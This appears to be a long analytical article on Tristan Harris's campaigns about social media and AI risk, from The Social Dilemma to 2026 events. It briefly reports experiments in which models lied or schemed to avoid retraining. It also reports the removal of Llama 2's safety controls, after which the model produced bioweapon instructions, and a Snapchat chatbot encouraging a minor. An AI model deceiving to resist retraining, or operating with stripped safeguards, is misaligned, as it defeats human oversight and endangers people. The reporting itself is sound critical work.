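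He compares this to climate change, telling Wiblin that scientists once studied dying coral and melting glaciers separately, before they had a single explanation for both. In his account, companies profit when people become more predictable, so their systems learn what each person will react to and supply more of it. He asks listeners to "zoom out and blur your eyes" because the algorithms change every month and any specific accusation soon goes out of date. That is a reasonable warning about individual studies, but it also makes the theory hard to test, and human downgrading has no measure comparable to the carbon dioxide and temperature readings that climate scientists use.

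Harris took the argument to Congress three times. In June 2019 he told a Senate subcommittee that platforms know as much about people as a priest or a lawyer does, and should have a similar duty to act in users' interest. He compared the platforms of the time to a priest who makes a living by selling access to the confession booth. In January 2020 he asked a House subcommittee to give existing agencies a "digital update", so that the health department, for example, could question platforms regularly about harm to users. In April 2021, testifying alongside executives from Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, he told senators that small repairs would not be enough while the business model stayed the same. Congress had enacted none of his proposals by the end of 2022.

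He made a more specific proposal to Wiblin, saying Congress could ban large platforms from targeting ads by behaviour and make them charge subscriptions, with a subsidized basic version for people who couldn't pay. Wiblin noted that Facebook earned only tens of cents for each hour an American spent on it, so many users could afford to pay that amount themselves.

### The Social Dilemma

Jeff Orlowski's documentary *The Social Dilemma* came out on Netflix on September 9, 2020, with Harris as its main interviewee. Its central claim is that social media companies make money by predicting and changing what people do, and that this business model drives addiction and political division. Between the interviews, actors play a family whose son is drawn into extremism through his phone, and three men who represent the algorithm influencing him. The film won two Emmy Awards in 2021.

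Harris said that 38 million households saw *The Social Dilemma* in its first 28 days, though Netflix then counted anyone who had watched for two minutes. He took the figure as a sign that people recognized their own experience. This seems to conflict with his argument that attention is a poor guide to what people want, since drivers also stare at car crashes.

Facebook published a seven-point rebuttal, *What 'The Social Dilemma' Gets Wrong* (2020). It complained that the filmmakers had interviewed no current employees of the companies and no experts who disagreed. It denied that its News Feed teams had incentives to increase time spent, citing the 50 million hours, and said that polarizing material was a tiny share of what most people saw. The complaint about one-sidedness is fair. The other points don't refute the main charge, because a company funded by advertising still needs people's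 attention, whatever targets it gives one team. Facebook also reported removing 22 million pieces of hate speech in a quarter, but that figure is hard to judge without knowing how many it missed.

Harris answered the charge of exaggeration by saying that Orlowski had filmed most of the interviews in early 2018, before the companies made changes. In the film, a former YouTube engineer describes the site recommending flat-earth videos to people who looked up the moon landing. Harris admitted to Wiblin that this no longer happened, and credited the change to years of "screaming at the top of our lungs". YouTube's changes are decent evidence that there had been a problem, but the filmmakers could have told viewers about them in 2020.

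His best evidence on extremism came from Facebook itself. In May 2020, *The Wall Street Journal* reported an internal finding that the company's recommendations accounted for 64 percent of the times people joined extremist groups. This shows how people found the groups, but not how much membership changed their views.

The main scientific objection is that unhappiness may lead teenagers to spend more time on their phones, and a survey that finds the two together can't show which came first. The link may also be small. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in their well-being. Wiblin, who had once shared the more alarming studies, told Harris that the effects seemed to shrink as the research improved.

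Harris deferred to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that averaging across all teenagers and all screens hides the harm that social media does to young girls in particular. Harris added that most technology executives he knew kept their own children off social media, which "really should tell you everything". Their decision shows what some well-informed parents fear, but they may know no more about causes than the researchers.

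Experiments are better suited to the question. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott et al., 2020) found that Americans who were paid to leave Facebook for four weeks became slightly happier and less polarized, but also less informed about the news. This supports Harris on the direction of the effect, at least for adults, but not on its size. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health at the population level.

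By 2026 the dispute had moved into court, with the Los Angeles trial over social media addiction. Such a case depends on whether a product's design harmed a particular person, which an average over hundreds of thousands of teenagers can neither prove nor rule out.

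## The turn to artificial intelligence (2017–2026)

Harris first made his argument about AI five years before ChatGPT came out. On November 1, 2017, while Facebook, Google and Twitter answered questions in Congress about Russia's use of their platforms, he told Stanford students that the industry had already built the kind of system AI safety researchers feared. Those researchers often use the thought experiment of a machine that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole world into them because nothing in its instructions gives it a reason to stop. Harris said this had "basically already happened" with recommendation feeds, and that people missed it because companies called them news feeds or recommended videos.

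### A runaway AI in the news feed

Harris argued that a company that depends on advertising needs people's attention, so it builds software to capture it. Zuckerberg might think he had programmed Facebook to make the world more open and connected, Harris said, but he had translated that goal into engaging people, so the software showed them whatever engaged them.

The software also keeps improving. A chess program begins with clumsy moves, then makes some clever ones, then beats Garry Kasparov, and it doesn't lose that ability afterward. Harris compared a feed to a chess program playing against the user's mind, choosing from millions of posts or videos the one most likely to hold them. Every click brings the company more attention and so more money, which pays for more computing power and better software.

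Harris rejected the common argument that someone could simply pull the plug on a runaway AI. In this case, he said, that would mean shutting down Facebook, which was physically possible but would have such large consequences for the business that nobody would do it. He also thought it useless to tell people to be more mindful with their phones, which he compared to telling a losing chess player to manage their relationship with chess. Within months, his own organization was giving similar advice. He said the only solution was to put the AI "on the same side of the table as us".

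The comparison works well for the system's goal. Safety researchers worry about machines that pursue a measurable stand-in for what people want, and time on screen is one. The comparison works less well for whether anyone can switch the system off. The paperclip machine escapes its makers' control, whereas Facebook changed its ranking two months after the talk and accepted a drop in use. Its engineers could control the feed, but the company was unwilling to give up the revenue. Harris partly conceded this when he described corporations as robots that have to maximize profit. If he is right, it is the company that nobody can switch off, and the remedy is regulation more than computer science.

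### The AI Dilemma

Harris and Raskin returned to the argument in early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old. The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) says in its notes to *The AI Dilemma* that they did so because what chief executives were telling the public differed from what people inside the AI labs were telling CHT. Harris told audiences it was like getting a call in 1944 from Robert Oppenheimer, warning that a dangerous technology was coming and asking for outside help. He said "Oppenheimer" stood for many worried people in the industry. He did not name them, so outsiders cannot check how many there were or what they said.

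Harris and Raskin showed their slides to media organizations and heads of institutions in New York, Washington and San Francisco. The version that spread online comes from a private gathering in San Francisco on March 9, 2023, the date given in the Center for Humane Technology's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). OpenAI released GPT-4 five days later. Harris and Raskin gave the talk again that May at Summit At Sea, according to Summit's *Center for Humane Technology Co-Founders Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin*.

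In the transcript published by The Singju Post, Harris calls social media humanity's "first contact" with AI. That AI only chose which existing post to show next, but he holds it responsible for addiction, polarization and other unintended harms. He calls generative AI, which creates text, images and sound, the second contact. Raskin connects the two with three rules. The first is that a new technology creates new responsibilities, as when cheap cameras led lawyers to invent a right to privacy. The second is that a technology starts a race if it gives its owners power, and the third is that the race ends in tragedy if nobody coordinates the racers.

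In 2023, companies were racing to release chatbots to the public. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months, compared with four and a half years for Facebook. Harris told the NBC anchor Lester Holt, in an interview excerpted in *Video Link*, that ChatGPT's launch was like a starting gun and that a race to deploy becomes a "race to recklessness". He wanted action before AI became as entangled with elections, childhood and the economy as social media had. Once a product is that entangled, he argued, a government can no longer remove it without doing serious damage.

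Their best example came from Snapchat, which had just added a chatbot called My AI. Raskin posed as a girl about to turn 13 who was going away with a man 18 years older. The chatbot said the trip sounded fun and, when Raskin asked about having sex for the first time, suggested candles and music. He called the competition behind such products a "race to intimacy", won by the company whose chatbot becomes the closest relationship in a person's life.

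Other parts of the talk were less rigorous. Raskin imagined "AlphaPersuade", a system that would learn persuasion by arguing against itself, as Google's AlphaGo learned Go, until it was more persuasive than any human. But Go has rules that determine who wins, and a program that learns to persuade copies of itself may not be able to persuade people. He also said that language models gain abilities suddenly as they grow, and that nobody can predict when. Later in 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford showed that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring and become smooth curves when researchers give partial credit. Harris and Raskin said GPT had nearly reached a nine-year-old's grasp of what other people are thinking. The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman had already found that trivial changes to the test questions made the model fail.

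Harris and Raskin were right about how fast AI was improving. Raskin told the audience that forecasters in 2021 had expected AI to reach 52 percent on a test of competition mathematics in four years, and that it had passed 50 percent in less than one. OpenAI's o1 model scored about 95 percent on the same test in 2024. Raskin's statement that 2024 would be "the last human election", after which the side with more computing power would win, can't be judged until 2028 at the earliest.

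### Half of AI researchers

Harris and Raskin said they had not come to discuss the "AGI apocalypse", in which AI surpasses people and destroys them. Yet Harris said at the start, and again near the end, that half of AI researchers believe there is a 10 percent or greater chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. He asked whether anyone would board a plane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing.

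The figure comes from the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* by AI Impacts, a research group. The group wrote to about 4,271 people who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2021, and 738 replied. It asked some of them how likely it was that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answer was 10 percent.

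Only 162 people answered that question, and 81 of them gave 10 percent or more. Sundin calculated in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* that the 162 were 4 percent of everyone AI Impacts had contacted. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, also checked the claim in spring 2023 and was not convinced by the survey.

The 4 percent figure is misleading. Katja Grace, who led the survey, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team shows most questions to a random portion of the respondents so that it can ask more questions overall. In the 2023 survey, people answered an average of 96 percent of the ordinary questions they saw. The true response rate for 2022 is therefore 17 percent, and the 162 people are a fair sample of those who replied. With a sample that small, chance alone could still move "half" by about eight percentage points in either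 direction.

Harris's wording is harder to defend. He left out disempowerment, which a respondent might find much more likely than extinction. He also chose the question with the higher median answer. AI Impacts asked 149 other respondents about extinction or disempowerment from AI for any reason, and their median was 5 percent. A broader risk can't be less likely than one of its parts, so at least one of the two medians reflects chance or the way people react to a vivid description. On a more general question, respondents gave an average chance of 24 percent to an extremely good outcome and 14 percent to an extremely bad one.

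Another concern is that the people who reply may not be representative. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the later survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she guesses that junior people and those eager to give their opinions are more likely to respond, and points out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Grace's best evidence against a large bias is that respondents who had barely thought about the subject gave the same median, 5 percent, as everyone else.

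Her team's 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents from six publication venues. Between 38 and 51 percent of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Harris's "half" is at the top of that range, but many researchers did report the fear he described.

The survey can't fully support the plane comparison. Aircraft engineers base their estimates on tests and crash records, while AI Impacts itself warns against treating its respondents' guesses as reliable forecasts. Sundin objected that there was no plane, since nobody knew how to build superintelligent AI, and that asking about its safety was like asking the Wright brothers about the safety of a jumbo jet. That objection was stronger in 2023 than it is now. It also does little to answer Harris's complaint that companies were releasing AI to the public before anyone knew whether it was safe.

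### The Senate forum and the Character.AI case

On September 13, 2023, Harris attended the first of Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's closed AI forums for senators, along with Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and OpenAI's Sam Altman. *The Washington Post* reported that Harris told the room his team had spent $800 and a few hours stripping the safety controls from Llama 2, a model Meta had released for anyone to download, and that the model had then produced instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg answered that such instructions were already on the internet. Neither man addressed whether the model would help a novice succeed where a search engine would not. The forums led to a policy road map in May 2024 but no general law on AI.

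Some critics thought Harris was worrying about the wrong things. In March 2023 he had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Margaret Mitchell and Angelina McMillan-Major, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that such letters focus on hypothetical disasters and leave out what companies do now, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. Harris had invited this criticism by telling an audience that month that he and Raskin were not talking about bias, fairness or lost jobs.

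Raskin answered in the talk that tackling harms one by one is playing "whack-a-mole", because the race will keep producing more. That is a reason to deal with the race, but it doesn't help someone already denied a loan by a biased system. The critics are also right about attention, since an audience that remembers a 10 percent chance of extinction may remember little else.

CHT gave a more practical answer by assisting in a lawsuit about the race to intimacy and a present harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself. He had formed an intense attachment to one of its chatbots. CHT was not a party to the case but gave Garcia's lawyers technical and policy advice, and its *Impact and Story* presents the litigation as an example of its influence.

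In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. The judge allowed Garcia to treat the app as a product with a defective design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology and hired its founders, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. Because of the settlement, no jury decided whether the design caused Sewell's death, but the May 2025 ruling gave later plaintiffs an argument to use.

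### The narrow path

By his April 2025 TED talk, *Why AI is our ultimate test and greatest invitation*, Harris was speaking openly about AI that people cannot control. He cited experiments in which models had lied or schemed to avoid retraining. He organized the talk around the choice of who should hold the power AI brings.

One approach to AI is to "let it rip" and give everyone the most capable systems. Businesses and scientists would benefit, but so would people who want to make deepfakes, break into computers or build biological weapons. Harris called the likely result chaos. The other is to "lock it down", leaving AI to a few companies or governments that can run it safely. He called the likely result dystopia, because those few would gain wealth and power that nobody could check. The "narrow path" between them is a world in which responsibility matches power at every level.

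Most protections against one outcome make the other more likely. If a government had stopped Meta from releasing Llama 2, fewer people could have misused it, but OpenAI and Google would have had less competition. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the competition argument for open models throughout 2023. Harris's formula doesn't determine how tightly to restrict a particular model, but it commits him to opposing both sides' simplest proposals. His examples were modest, including product liability, whistleblower protections and limits on AI companions for children.

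He spent as much of the talk on fatalism. He argued that companies build dangerous systems because each believes that someone else will if it does not, and that this belief is self-fulfilling. He wanted people to regard stopping the race as difficult rather than impossible, and pointed to the treaties that limited nuclear testing and ozone-depleting chemicals.

### The AI Doc and the Human Movement

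Harris reached another large audience through *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in American cinemas on March 27, 2026, and later streamed on Peacock. The filmmaker Daniel Roher began work on it when he was about to become a father, and interviewed heads of AI companies, researchers, and critics. The interviews with company heads address one complaint about *The Social Dilemma*, which included no interviews with current employees of the companies it accused.

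The Center for Humane Technology used the film *The AI Doc* to recruit supporters. When viewers ask what to do next, it refers them to its AI Roadmap, a report on laws, product design and social norms, and to the Human Movement, a campaign meant to give ordinary people a say in decisions about AI. Both start from the same seven principles.

| Principle | What CHT wants |
|---|---|
| Safety and transparency | Companies test products before release and carry the burden of proof |
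| Duty of care | AI companies face the same liability as makers of drugs and cars |
| Human well-being | Companies do not design AI to mimic people |
| Work and dignity | AI makes people more capable, and everyone shares the gains |
| Rights and freedom | AI serves its users and does not harvest their data or attention |
| International limits | Governments coordinate before anyone crosses dangerous lines |
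| Balanced power | The public helps decide how companies build and govern AI |

Harris had raised several of these ideas before. He asked senators in 2019 to give platforms a duty to act in users' interest, and in *The AI Dilemma* he compared untested chatbots to untested drugs and aircraft. In that talk he and Raskin also relayed proposals that companies should know who is using their models and should pay for the damage if a model leaks. The principle on work is newer and more ambitious than the others. A legislature could write a testing rule fairly quickly, but sharing productivity gains across a whole economy would need taxes or ownership rules that the principle does not specify.

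The campaign's allies agree on little else. CHT endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March statement on keeping humans in charge of AI, alongside the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. A coalition this wide is useful in a divided Congress, but it may be harder to hold together once its members have to choose between goals such as slowing automation and slowing research.

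### The race in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and accused AI companies of knowingly gambling with human lives. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, backed him publicly and put the odds of human extinction within ten years above 10 percent. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or fear marketing, weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. Members of the Trump administration also questioned the timing, with midterm elections less than two months away.

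The charge that these warnings are marketing is awkward for Harris, since the ones he passes on come largely from people who work for the AI companies. But Axios points out that Hubinger's estimate was not new. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to speak freely, had already put the risk at 10 to 20 percent.

Harris gave a series of interviews that autumn. TMZ's *A.I. Ethicist Tristan Harris Says Tech Race Is Battle of Companies, Countries* (2026) summarizes his view of the tech race as a contest between companies, countries and billionaires' egos, with some room for optimism. He explained that optimism in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), saying the race will change once "the fear of all of us losing" exceeds each side's fear of losing to the other.

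This is his answer to the most common objection to slowing down, that China would win. His earlier answer was weaker. In 2023 he and Raskin argued that reckless releases damage American society and help China, whose companies copied American open models, and that the Chinese government would not let the public use chatbots it couldn't control. The government approved public chatbots that August, and by early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek was releasing leading open models.

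The argument from shared fear holds no matter who is ahead, but only if each government believes that the other is also afraid and will keep its word. Harris's usual precedent is nuclear arms control, which left only nine countries with the bomb. He admitted in 2023 that AI would be far harder to contain, because it needs no uranium and spreads "like calculus". Yet in the same talk he praised American export controls on advanced chips for slowing China. If chips are the scarce ingredient, inspectors could count them, and his case for a treaty is stronger than the comparison with calculus suggests.

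Companies face the same problem on a smaller scale. Harris discussed Coxon's resignation for Fox News Radio's *Extra* (2026) before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had responded to it publicly. In his response, Amodei called for a collective effort to slow development.
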